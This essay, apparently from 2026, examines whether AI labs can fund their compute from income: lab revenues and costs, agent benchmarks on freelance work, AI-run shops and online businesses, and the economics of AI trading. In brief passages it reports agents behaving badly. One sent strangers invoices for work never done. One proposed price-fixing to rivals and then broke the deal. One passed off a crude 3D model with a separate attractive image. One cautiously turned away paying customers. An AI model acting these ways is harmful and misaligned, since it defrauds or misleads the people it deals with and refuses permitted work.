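Replacing its staff with AI would save a lab little compared with what it spends on compute. By the same figures, if Anthropic had employed nobody in the third quarter, it would have saved at most $1.7 billion, or about a sixth of its compute bill, and it would presumably have needed more compute to do the staff's work.

Small changes in prices or compute costs could have decided whether Anthropic made a profit or a loss in the third quarter. Lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, roughly the size of the operating loss, though higher prices might also have driven some customers away. To break even with the donation charge included, Anthropic needed to spend $567 million less on compute. Buying its $5.0 billion of short-term capacity on long contracts would have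 saved enough if the short-term price was more than about 13 per cent above the long-term price. Anthropic describes the premium as significant, so it was probably at least that high.

A lab that stayed at Anthropic's September size and rented all its compute could therefore probably already do without new outside investment. That is a change from 2025, and it makes the idea that income from AI might pay for its compute much less far-fetched than when Altman's audience laughed at him.

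### OpenAI

OpenAI has not matched Anthropic's results, which would be weak evidence about the industry if no other lab could match them. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Together, these figures imply costs of about $21 billion. Companies usually leave share-based pay out of adjusted figures, so the full loss was probably larger.

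OpenAI seems to fail the break-even test because its revenue doesn't cover its compute, let alone its other costs. Its compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, which would mean about 80 cents of revenue per dollar of compute. The estimate is rough because spending was rising through the year and nobody outside the company knows exactly how much it spent in the third quarter.

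Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, which complicates the comparison. Both sell some of their services through partners such as cloud companies. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and the partner's share as a cost, while OpenAI's usual figures leave out the partner's share. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) later explained that this figure included an upward adjustment to match Anthropic's method.

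Anthropic's method adds the same amount to revenue and to other costs, so it raises both revenue per dollar of compute and the threshold. Suppose a lab spends $10 on compute and $4 on other things, and customers pay $20, of which a partner keeps $5. Under Anthropic's method, revenue is $20 and other costs are $9, so the ratio is 2.0 and the threshold is 1.82. Under OpenAI's method, revenue is $15 and other costs are $4, so the ratio is 1.5 and the threshold is 1.36. The lab's profit is $1 under both methods. Comparing the two labs' ratios directly therefore exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but changing the method would not turn OpenAI's loss into a profit.

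At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI loses about $44 billion a year. To operate at its present size without drawing on investors' money, the company would need its AI to earn roughly that much more at no additional cost. Either customers would have to pay about twice as much for the same computing, or the AI would have to make the money in some other way.

It isn't obvious from the two labs' accounts why they differ so much. OpenAI spends money serving an enormous number of users who pay little or nothing. It has also committed to spending more on compute in 2026 than Anthropic did. Some of that spending may pay off later, as Anthropic's did when its revenue per dollar of compute tripled between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. OpenAI could conceivably do the same, but its growing loss doesn't prove that it will.

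### Labs funded by a parent

Google and Meta paid for their AI research with advertising revenue, so they never had to raise venture capital for it. Because this money comes from a lab's own parent company, it isn't outside investment, and most of it isn't AI-generated income either. Such a lab can lose money for years as long as the parent's executives are willing to support it.

The parent companies are very rich. Google's revenue was $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a headline in Caijing, or about seven and a half times Anthropic's. But The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that by late October, data centre construction had pushed free cash flow below zero at both Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Their ordinary businesses still made plenty of cash, but they were spending more than that on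 buildings and machines, and had to cover the difference from savings or by borrowing.

The finances of the most successful advertising businesses are a poor guide to whether a lab with a tenth of their revenue can pay for frontier compute from income, because Google buys equipment and Anthropic rents it. Google also builds far more than its own lab uses. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion, and Google has to buy chips and put up buildings before it can collect most of that. Some of the machines that reduce Google's free cash flow therefore help Anthropic report a positive figure.

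The negative figures show how much harder self-funding becomes when a company has to own its compute. Alphabet could almost certainly fund its lab from advertising if it stopped building compute for other customers. A lab with no parent company, and no suppliers willing to build for it, would have to buy its compute with income that is a small fraction of Alphabet's.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, became part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX has income from launches and satellite internet, but it has also relied heavily on investors. It raised $75 billion when it first sold shares to the public in June, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) puts the total at $85.7 billion once the banks that managed the sale had bought the additional shares they were entitled to. Tully describes SpaceX's capital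 expenditure as "mushrooming". SpaceX also earns money by renting compute to Anthropic, so Anthropic's customers are indirectly helping to support one of its competitors.

xAI therefore shows that having a parent is no guarantee of independence from outside money. It moves the dependence up a level, since anyone who wanted to put financial pressure on xAI would have to persuade SpaceX's shareholders or lenders, who may care more about rockets.

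### A company without outside investors

Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to a service that makes pictures from written descriptions, has never taken outside investment. Its founder, David Holz, told The Register in August 2022 that the company was already profitable, months after it opened to users. It has since remained independent, while almost every comparable company has raised money.

Disney and Universal, which sued Midjourney for copyright infringement in June 2025, put its 2024 revenue at $300 million. Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so Midjourney's entire 2024 revenue would have covered that bill for less than three days. Paying for one 100-day training run on half a gigawatt would have taken six years of revenue at that level, with nothing spent on anything else.

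Midjourney could manage without investors because image models were much cheaper to train than the most capable language models, and because it charged for its service early on. It also didn't have to pay for data centres. Google announced in 2023 that Midjourney would train its models on Google's chips and rent more computing power from Google's cloud business. Midjourney is good evidence that an AI company can fund its growth from its own sales, but weaker evidence that a company could do so at the frontier, because its own models were far less expensive to develop.

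The nearest thing to an exception is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that a hedge fund paid for with profits from trading.

### What Anthropic raised anyway

Anthropic kept raising money from investors in 2026, although its business brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It announced a $30 billion round in February and raised another $65 billion in late May. In a statement published by GIC, the Singaporean state investment fund that helped lead the May round, Anthropic said it would use the money for safety research, products and partnerships, and expanding compute to meet growing demand. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

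The larger figure of $93.5 billion for the same sale includes shares that the banks had an option to buy afterwards, equal to 15 per cent of the original number. Very little of the money went to earlier investors selling their shares. Anthropic planned to sell 801 million of the first 825 million shares itself, along with any that the banks bought under their option, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before it set the price.

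The May round and the November sale together brought in at least $146 billion, or about $158 billion with the option. Even the lower figure is nearly eight times the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of the year, and more than 40 times its free cash flow in the first half.

Some of this may have been good timing. Investors were eager and the price was high, and a company that can sell a small part of itself for $81 billion has reason to do so even if it doesn't need the cash that year. But Anthropic had promised to buy far more compute than its current income could support. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that it will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. Sales will cover most of it if customers keep buying at the recent pace. If demand for products such as its coding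 assistant is close to saturation, as Williams thinks possible, Anthropic will have to pay its suppliers with money it raised from investors.

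## Estimating what AI agents could earn by working and running businesses

A lab that wanted more income than its customers now provide could have its agents do whole jobs for pay or run businesses. In 2026 the best agent on the main test of freelance work could finish about a sixth of the projects well enough for a client to accept. The real businesses that researchers handed to AI lost money, except for vending machines. The market for digital work is easily large enough to pay for frontier compute, but a lab's profit from it would depend on how far prices fell once several labs were selling similar agents.

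### Finishing jobs for pay

In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which is the closest thing to a test of paid work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains how it works. Freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs, supplied projects they had already completed, along with the client's brief, the files they worked from and the price. The 240 projects that passed the organisers' checks had cost $143,991 in total, or about $600 each on average. An agent gets the same brief and files. Three experts compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good.

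When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. Some of the improvement came from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticised each draft. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice, so the best agents can probably do more now.

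Nobody paid Fable 5 for this work, but if the projects it completed had average prices, they were worth about $22,750, or $95 for each project it attempted. The organisers let it use up to $150 of computing per project, at the prices Anthropic charges customers, so it would have made money only if it used less than $95 per project on average.

A freelancer who delivered five unusable jobs for every good one would also soon run out of clients. To avoid that, an agent would have to recognise its own failures, and current models are poor at this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it on older models and tried it on newer ones. It passed 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's projects, while human experts passed 8.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture it had made separately in an image generator, and a judge would miss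 the mismatch if it never opened the 3D file.

Agents do far better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, which covers 44 occupations in nine industries that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model matched or beat human professionals on 84.9 per cent of tasks. The same model succeeded on 6.3 per cent of the freelance projects. A typical GDPval task requires a single document, such as a one-page plan of where a touring band's equipment goes on stage, whereas many of the freelance projects require several files and specialist design software. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the agents' success rate was no lower on freelance projects that took humans longer.

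OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval leaves out work that needs several drafts or context built up over time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. Both tests also give the agent its tasks, so it never has to find a client.

### Running a business

Andon Labs, which tests how AI systems behave when they run businesses, started with a simulation. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock by email from suppliers who may try to cheat it, sets prices, handles refunds and pays $2 a day for the site. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, the best result on the leaderboard, and Claude Opus 5 was second among the models with $11,182. The top score has risen by about $822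 a month as new models have come out.

It would take 2.6 million vending machines, all run as well as Astra's, to cover Anthropic's compute bill of $39 billion a year. The scores also don't include the cost of running the model.

The same company helped Anthropic put a real AI-run shop in its San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic admits that the first version lost money, partly because employees persuaded the AI to sell them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to technews' *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account. This encouraged Andon Labs to move on to bigger businesses, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

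Businesses run by AI agents have done badly so far. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the founders gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. By September the shop was losing money fast, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a visitor's account that it had no customers.

An AI agent called Mona ran a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. In about its first month, the café sold $5,700 of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, partly on set-up costs and 3,000 rubber gloves (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Set-up costs would have faded by November, but most days brought fewer than ten purchases (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). On many days, running the model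 cost at least as much as the café took in, before rent and wages.

High-street shops would be hard to start with because they have to pay rent and human staff. A lab would more likely choose online businesses, which it could copy cheaply. Andon Labs tried this at the end of November 2026, when it had three of the newest models run five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and let them choose what to sell. Each business had a bank account, a website and a way to take payments, but no human help and no permission to contact strangers (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

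| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least, and it was so cautious that it turned away paying customers. Fable's result is more informative. It made most of its money from sensible products: same-day funeral programmes and energy reports that builders need for permits. It lost about $1,013, so it must have spent about $1,711. Only 1.7 per cent of people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent and the same average sale, Fable would have taken in about $1,640 and nearly broken even, ignoring the cost of running the model and filling the extra orders. The trial was also very short, at three days in the run-up to Christmas.

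All 12 sales came through Google's advertising service. A lab that started a million such businesses would bid against itself for the same clicks, so its advertising costs would probably rise faster than its sales.

Bottleneck Labs, a startup that runs similar trials, used fewer rules and got worse results. In its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they used about $2,800 of computing, spent another $360 and earned nothing. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers more than $12,000 of invoices for work it had not done, which the company cancelled. An earlier trial, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, gave an agent an iPhone app with 61 users. The agent improved the code, spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

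In both companies' online trials, agents had more trouble finding buyers than making a product. A lab could help with that, because it already has a well-known name, a sales team and a customer list. The trials therefore probably understate what a lab could earn with agents of the same ability.

### An estimate from the size of the market

None of these trials was meant to show how much agents could earn in total. One way to estimate that is to start with what people now charge for the work and reduce it step by step:

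income left = V × a × s × (p × (1 − k) − c)

V is the yearly value of the work at human prices, a is the share of that work agents can do, and s is the lab's share of the agents' work. The agents' price, p, and the cost of their own computing, c, are both expressed as fractions of the human price. Other costs take a fraction k of revenue.

The low and high cases can use the same values for k and c. The value of k is about a third, as it was for Anthropic in the third quarter without the donation charge. The $150 limit on Fable 5's computing is a useful guide for c. Anthropic charges customers nearly seven times what the computing costs it, so $150 of computing at customer prices costs Anthropic about $22, just under 4 per cent of an average $600 project.

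The low case covers only the kinds of freelance work that people already buy online. Upwork's clients spend roughly $4 billion a year through the site, and a guess for the whole market is ten times that, or about $40 billion. The low case assumes that agents do 16 per cent of this work, the share Fable 5 did in the test, and charge half the human price.

The high case covers every job that people could do from home. *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) found that these jobs account for 46 per cent of American wages, which would now be about $5.5 trillion a year. Doubling that to include the rest of the world gives $11 trillion. In this case, agents do half of the work for a tenth of what people are paid. In both cases, the lab gets a third of the agents' business.

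| $ billion a year | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Work at human prices | 40 | 11,000 |
| Part that agents do | 6.4 | 5,500 |
| Part that this lab's agents do | 2.1 | 1,830 |
| The lab's revenue | 1.07 | 183 |
| Other costs | 0.36 | 61 |
| The agents' own computing | 0.09 | 73 |
| Income left for frontier compute | 0.6 | 49 |
| Share of Anthropic's compute expense | 1.6% | About 125% |

The low case would pay for about six days of Anthropic's compute. The high case would pay for more than a year, but it requires agents that can replace half of all remote workers, which is far more than completing a sixth of freelance projects.

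Some of the $49 billion would also replace revenue the lab already earns. Some clients now rent the lab's model to do the work themselves, and if they bought the finished work instead, the lab would lose those rental fees. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

The price matters most in the high case. At a tenth of the human price the lab keeps $49 billion, but at 6 per cent it keeps nothing, because revenue only just covers the agents' computing and the other costs. At that lower price, the lab would only break even however large the market was.

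### How far prices could fall

Customers can choose from several models that perform almost equally well. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models' work on GDPval tasks head to head and gives each model a chess-style rating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Under the usual chess formula, a ten-point lead means winning about 51 per cent of comparisons, and the margin of error is larger than the lead. Both rivals came out only a month after Opus 5.5.

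Some customers have already found much cheaper models. According to BigGo Finance's *Revolut's David Abitbol Says Self-Hosted GLM Models Cut AI Coding Costs 90%* (2026), the bank Revolut now does most of its AI coding with a Chinese model that anyone can download. Running it on rented or owned chips costs 30 cents per million tokens (the units of text that models process), about a tenth of what Revolut had been paying Anthropic and OpenAI. Revolut still uses their models in exceptional cases, so it thinks they are worth the higher price for some work.

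Agents might try to keep prices up by agreeing not to undercut each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version of the vending simulation where several models run machines on the same street, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. Such an agreement between real companies would usually be illegal.

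Falling prices don't always mean falling revenue, though. *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* (Stan, 2026) describes companies struggling to control their AI spending even as each token became far cheaper. If both changes in the title apply to the same customers over the same period, those customers were using 150 times as many tokens. Cheap agents might likewise take on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. That would increase V in the formula, but the lab would still have to charge enough to profit on each job.

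### Keeping the best model in-house

One response to falling prices is to stop selling the best model. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay, argues that labs will eventually have to make a profit because investors can afford only about one more round of losses. In its account, labs can't cut research without falling behind, and they can't charge much more because makers of open models can learn from a frontier model's answers and catch up in six to 12 months. It concludes that the remaining option is for labs to use their best models in-house, either through partnerships or through companies inside the lab.

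The essay adds that an advantage is worth more when fewer firms have it, and suggests that its total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms. An advantage worth $100 million to one firm would then be worth $50 million to two firms combined, or $25 million each. In the usual textbook model of competition between a few sellers, the total falls more slowly. Two firms together make 89 per cent of what one would make alone, and five make 56 per cent. Even so, a lab that sells its model to every firm in an industry can charge each of them only for a small advantage, since their competitors have it too. Trading is the essay's main example.

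Bayesian Investor, a blogger, made a similar argument in 2025, imagining labs as incubators that own startups staffed by AI. The lab would keep the share of the startups' value that venture capitalists now take, and it could do less safety testing because only its own employees would use the model. The blogger guesses that between 2028 and 2033 a leading lab might create one to ten successful startups a year, each worth between $1 billion and $100 billion. The total would be between $1 billion and $1 trillion a year, a range too wide to narrow the estimate much. These figures are also valuations, so the lab would have to sell shares in the startups to outside investors to get most of the money quickly.

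In-house use is worthwhile only if it earns more than the $6.80 or so that Anthropic gets from customers for each dollar of computing. If an agent's computing costs 4 per cent of the human price, the lab can match that $6.80 by charging 27 per cent of the human price for finished work, assuming other costs take the same share of revenue either way. In the low case, where agents charge half the human price, finished work earns $12.50 per dollar of computing, more than selling access would. In the high case it earns $2.50, so the lab would do better to sell access, as long as customers still paid today's prices.

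In-house use therefore looks best in small markets where prices have stayed high. But the low case assumes that agents choose only jobs they can finish, and their ability to identify those jobs matters nearly as much as their ability to do them. If Fable 5 had to attempt about six projects to complete one, its computing would cost 25 per cent of the human price, and each dollar spent on computing would earn only $2.

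The speed at which rivals catch up is an argument both for and against in-house use. If an open model matches the lab's best one within a year, the lab's own businesses lose their advantage too, and most businesses take longer than that to build. Andon Labs compared Chinese and Western models in the vending simulation and found a lag of only about 111 days. Bayesian Investor expects similar AIs to have similar ideas, so several labs might start the same company at the same time. A short lead is worth most when the lab can quickly turn it into something that lasts, such as a patent or a loyal customer base.

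Each industry also has requirements that a better model doesn't remove. Banks need licences, hospitals hold the data that medical companies need, and large firms buy from salespeople they know. Even the tiny online businesses faced such requirements. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and asked for human help 21 times, while Fable refused to make up a date of birth for a form that required one. A lab can hire people to meet these requirements, but it has to do so again for every industry it enters. If it sells access to its models instead, its customers have already met them.

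The lab also learns what works from those customers. The essay presents it as a problem that Cursor, a coding tool built on other companies' models, can see which changes programmers accept and train its own models on them. If this data is useful to Cursor, a lab that stopped serving customers would lose valuable data as well as revenue.

A lab could do both, however, by keeping each new model to itself for a few months and then selling it. The essay says labs have started to do this for reasons beyond safety testing. The lab would lose only the extra that customers would have paid for the newer model in those months. This makes in-house use much more plausible as an addition to a lab's sales than as a replacement for them.

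### Drug discovery as an example

Drugs may be the best case for in-house use, because a patent can protect a discovery for years after rivals have caught up. According to the essay, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, which might help it discover drugs with AI. The purchase fits a plan to own drugs, but it would be just as useful for selling better tools to drug companies, so it is weak evidence that in-house use has begun.

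The potential income from new drugs is large. Bayesian Investor, citing Eli Lilly's success, suggests that a treatment for ageing might be worth a trillion dollars. Twenty more ordinary drugs, each making a profit of $2 billion a year, would cover Anthropic's compute expense at its third-quarter rate, though few successful drugs make that much.

DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, estimated that companies spend about $1.4 billion for each drug that regulators approve, including spending on failures. Twenty approved drugs would cost $28 billion, which is less than one year of Anthropic's compute and well within its cash reserves. Only about 12 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, so the lab would need to start trials of about 170 drugs to get twenty approved. An AI that picked better candidates could reduce that number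 considerably.

AI could do less to shorten the delay. In the same study, human trials and approval took an average of about eight years, mostly because researchers have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them. A lab that began its first trials in 2027 could expect its first sales in about 2035, and it would have to pay for both the trials and its chips until then. Including the return that the money could have earned elsewhere during the wait raises the cost of each approved drug from $1.4 billion to $2.6 billion.

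The lab could get paid sooner by selling promising drugs to a pharmaceutical company before the trials. The buyer would want to check the evidence itself and to receive a large share of the eventual profit for taking on the risk.

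## Estimating what AI trading could earn

Jane Street, a trading firm with about 3,500 employees, took in roughly as much in 2025 as Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. A lab would find that hard to copy, because large orders move prices against the trader and an edge shrinks when rivals find it too. Public tests of AI models have not shown an edge close to large enough. DeepSeek, the best-known lab funded by trading profits, began taking outside money in 2026.

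### What the best traders make

Jane Street earned a record $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, Reuters reported (Sen, 2026). Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) gives the same figure, with $15.5 billion of it earned in the fourth quarter. The table compares Anthropic's yearly compute bill of about $39 billion with what Jane Street and other successful firms made. The bank and trading-firm figures come from Sen, and the hedge fund figures from a survey that Institutional Investor (2026) describes.

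| Firm | 2025 result, $ billion | Kind of figure | Share of Anthropic's yearly compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 39.6 | Trading revenue | 100% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 35.8 | Trading revenue | 91% |
| TCI | 18.9 | Gains for fund investors | 48% |
| Bridgewater | 15.6 | Gains for fund investors | 40% |
| D.E. Shaw | 12.7 | Gains for fund investors | 32% |
| Hudson River Trading | 12.3 | Trading revenue | 31% |
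| Citadel Securities | 12.2 | Trading revenue | 31% |

Jane Street has to pay its staff and other costs out of its revenue. Wikipedia's article *Jane Street Capital* reports a net profit of $6.9 billion on revenue of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025. At the same margin, its full-year profit would have been about $27 billion, enough to pay for eight months of Anthropic's compute.

Jane Street's trading revenue also includes gains from investing in an AI lab, so not all of it shows what trading could earn in place of such investment. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that private investments added about $830 million to the firm's trading revenue in the third quarter of 2025, or about 12 per cent, and that Anthropic accounted for most of it. 桦林舞王's Chinese-language article *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic爆赚50倍* (2026) reports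 that Jane Street paid almost $100 million for Anthropic shares in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to sell them, and that their value has since risen more than fiftyfold.

The combined revenue of all non-bank trading firms is not much larger than Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute bills. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) puts that revenue at $114 billion for 2025. The firms made $84.3 billion of it by trading and investing their own capital, and $30.2 billion from market-making, which means standing ready to buy or sell at quoted prices and keeping the difference. The two companies' compute bills add up to about $90 billion a year, more than the firms made from trading and investing their own capital. Banks took in another $260.7 billion, but a large part of their work is arranging complicated trades for big clients, which depends on relationships and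 licences as well as on predicting prices. The analysts who compiled these totals could not tell whether revenue would stay near its 2025 level or fall.

The hedge fund figures overstate what managers earn, because most of the gains belong to clients and managers keep only fees. A rising market also produced much of the gain. The twenty most successful managers returned 15.7 per cent in 2025, while a broad index of hedge funds returned 12.6 per cent. Their combined gain of $115.8 billion implies assets of about $740 billion, so the extra 3.1 percentage points come to $23 billion, enough to pay for seven months of compute at one lab.

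Good fund managers often limit how much money they manage. Citadel's hedge fund business has given back more than $32 billion to its investors since 2017, even though a larger fund would normally bring in more fees. Renaissance Technologies has gone further with Medallion, which may have the best long-run record of any fund. It admits only its own staff and a few associates, and for years it has kept the fund at around $10 billion by paying out the profits. *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, puts Medallion's average return at 66 per cent a year before fees. On $10 billion that is $6.6 billion, enough to pay for two months of Anthropic's compute. Renaissance would have every reason to run $100 billion if it could earn the same return, but Medallion profits from small, brief mispricings, and bigger orders would remove them before the fund had finished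 trading.

### Whose money a successful trader takes

Investors can make money by holding shares while the market rises, without anyone else losing money. According to SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026), the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 19.5 per cent in the year to July 2026, including dividends. A lab would have needed $200 billion of shares to make $39 billion that way, and it could have done so without AI by buying an index fund, as anyone can.

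To do better than the market, a trader has to take money from other traders. Suppose a lab's AI correctly predicts that a share costing $100 today will cost $103 tomorrow, and buys it from a pension fund. The company is worth the same whoever owns the share, so the lab is $3 better off and the pension fund $3 worse off than if they had not traded. The economist William Sharpe made the general argument in 1991. All investors together own the whole market, so their average return before costs must equal the market's return. If some beat it, others must fall short by the same number of dollars.

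Traders are sometimes willing to pay for a quick trade. A pension fund that needs cash this afternoon, for example, may be happy to sell at a slightly low price to someone who will buy at once. Market makers earn their living this way, but non-bank firms earned only $30.2 billion from market-making in 2025, across all the markets they served. To earn $39 billion, a lab would have to replace all of those firms and still find more revenue, or else win most of the money from traders who did not intend to give it up. Traders who keep losing to a lab's AI can trade less or buy a better model of their own.

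### How large orders use up the edge

The other limit on a trader is price impact. To buy a large number of shares, a trader first takes the cheapest offers and then has to accept dearer ones, while other traders notice the demand and raise their prices. A widely used rule of thumb, the square-root law, estimates the effect:

price impact = v × √(Q ÷ V)

Here Q is the value the trader buys or sells in a day, V is the total value everyone trades that day, and v is the daily volatility, or how far a price typically moves in a day. Because of the square root, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

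For American shares, $1 trillion is a reasonable round figure for V. Bloomberg's *US Stock Turnover Tops $1 Trillion a Day Amid Trading Surge* (2026) reports an average of $1.03 trillion a day in January 2026, and Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) gives a record $1.29 trillion for June. A reasonable figure for v is 2 per cent. SIFMA's report puts the market index's expected volatility in July at 17.2 per cent a year, or about 1.1 per cent a day. Single shares move more than the index because many of their separate rises and falls cancel out in it.

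Suppose a lab's AI has an edge of 0.1 per cent, or 10 cents per $100 traded. If it trades $100 million a day, the price impact is 0.02 per cent, so the lab keeps 8 cents per $100 and makes $80,000 a day. At $2.5 billion a day, the impact is 0.1 per cent and the profit is zero. At $5 billion a day, the lab loses about $2 million a day, even though the AI's predictions are just as good.

The best size lies between the first two. The daily profit is:

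profit = Q × (e − v√(Q ÷ V))

where e is the edge. Profit is highest when the price impact equals two-thirds of the edge, which happens at Q = 4Ve² ÷ 9v². Substituting this into the formula gives:

best daily profit = 4Ve³ ÷ 27v²

With an edge of 0.1 per cent, the most profitable amount to trade is about $1.1 billion a day, which yields a profit of $370,000 a day. Over the 252 trading days in a year, that adds up to $93 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in a day.

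| Edge | Value traded per day | Share of all trading | Best yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0.3 billion | 0.03% | $12 million |
| 0.1% | $1.1 billion | 0.1% | $93 million |
| 0.2% | $4.4 billion | 0.4% | $750 million |
| 0.5% | $28 billion | 2.8% | $11.7 billion |
| 0.75% | $62 billion | 6.2% | $39 billion |
| 1% | $111 billion | 11% | $93 billion |

Profit rises with the cube of the AI's predictive edge, so doubling the edge multiplies profit by eight. This is the best reason to take AI trading seriously, since a modest improvement could turn a model that was useless as a source of funds into an important one. But the starting point is low. To match Anthropic's compute bill, the AI would need an edge of about 0.75 per cent on about 6 per cent of all American share trading. Because it also has to sell whatever it buys, each position would have to gain about 1.5 per cent on average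 before price impact.

After price impact, the lab would keep a third of its edge, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly $16 trillion it would trade in a year. Jane Street traded about $2 trillion of shares a month in 2024, according to Wikipedia. At that volume, its total revenue in 2025 would equal only 0.17 per cent of the value of the shares it traded. The percentage it earned on shares must be lower, because some of the revenue came from bonds, options and stakes in private companies.

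The calculation leaves out fees, taxes, interest on borrowing and other costs that would reduce the profit. It also uses the same edge for every trade, whereas a real trader takes the best opportunities first, so the average edge falls as the trader grows. The square-root law comes from records of individual orders, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a trader who accounted for 6 per cent of the market every day and whose methods others were trying to work out.

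Other simplifications make trading look less profitable than it is. The early part of an order goes through at better prices than the last part, but the formula applies the full price movement to all of it. Market makers avoid some price impact by posting offers and waiting, which is partly how Jane Street makes so much on a thin margin. A lab could also trade bonds, currencies, commodities and foreign shares. If those made the market ten times as large, with the same volatility, the edge the lab needed would fall from 0.75 to about 0.35 per cent. Separately, using the index's volatility of 1.1 per cent for single shares would reduce the edge from 0.75 to 0.5 per cent, though the lab would then have to do about 9 per cent of all trading. None of these changes brings the required edge close to 0.1 per cent.

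### When rivals find the same edge

All of these estimates assume only one trader has the edge. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects the simplest AI-run hedge funds to learn from mostly the same data, make mostly the same trades and compete away most of their advantage. The blogger thinks that labs could do somewhat better by adding creative prompts and some randomness, and that they might create a new fund every month, each worth a few billion dollars.

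The price-impact formula can show how much competition costs. If n traders have the same edge and each chooses the size that suits it best, their combined daily profit is:

4n²Ve³ ÷ ((2n + 1)³v²)

With n = 1 this is the earlier formula. A lab that could make $39 billion a year alone would make about $17 billion if one rival had the same edge, and about $4 billion if four did. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* gives a harsher rule, under which doubling the number of firms halves the total they make. The lab would then make about $10 billion with one rival and $1.6 billion with four.

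Rivals would probably arrive soon, given how quickly other labs have matched each new model. The trading firms are also well equipped. According to the article by 桦林舞王, Jane Street has built a data centre in Texas with 4,032 AI chips and has agreed to buy about $6 billion of computing from the cloud company CoreWeave. A lab's AI would therefore trade against firms with good models of their own, and if the lab sold access to its best model, some of those firms would buy it.

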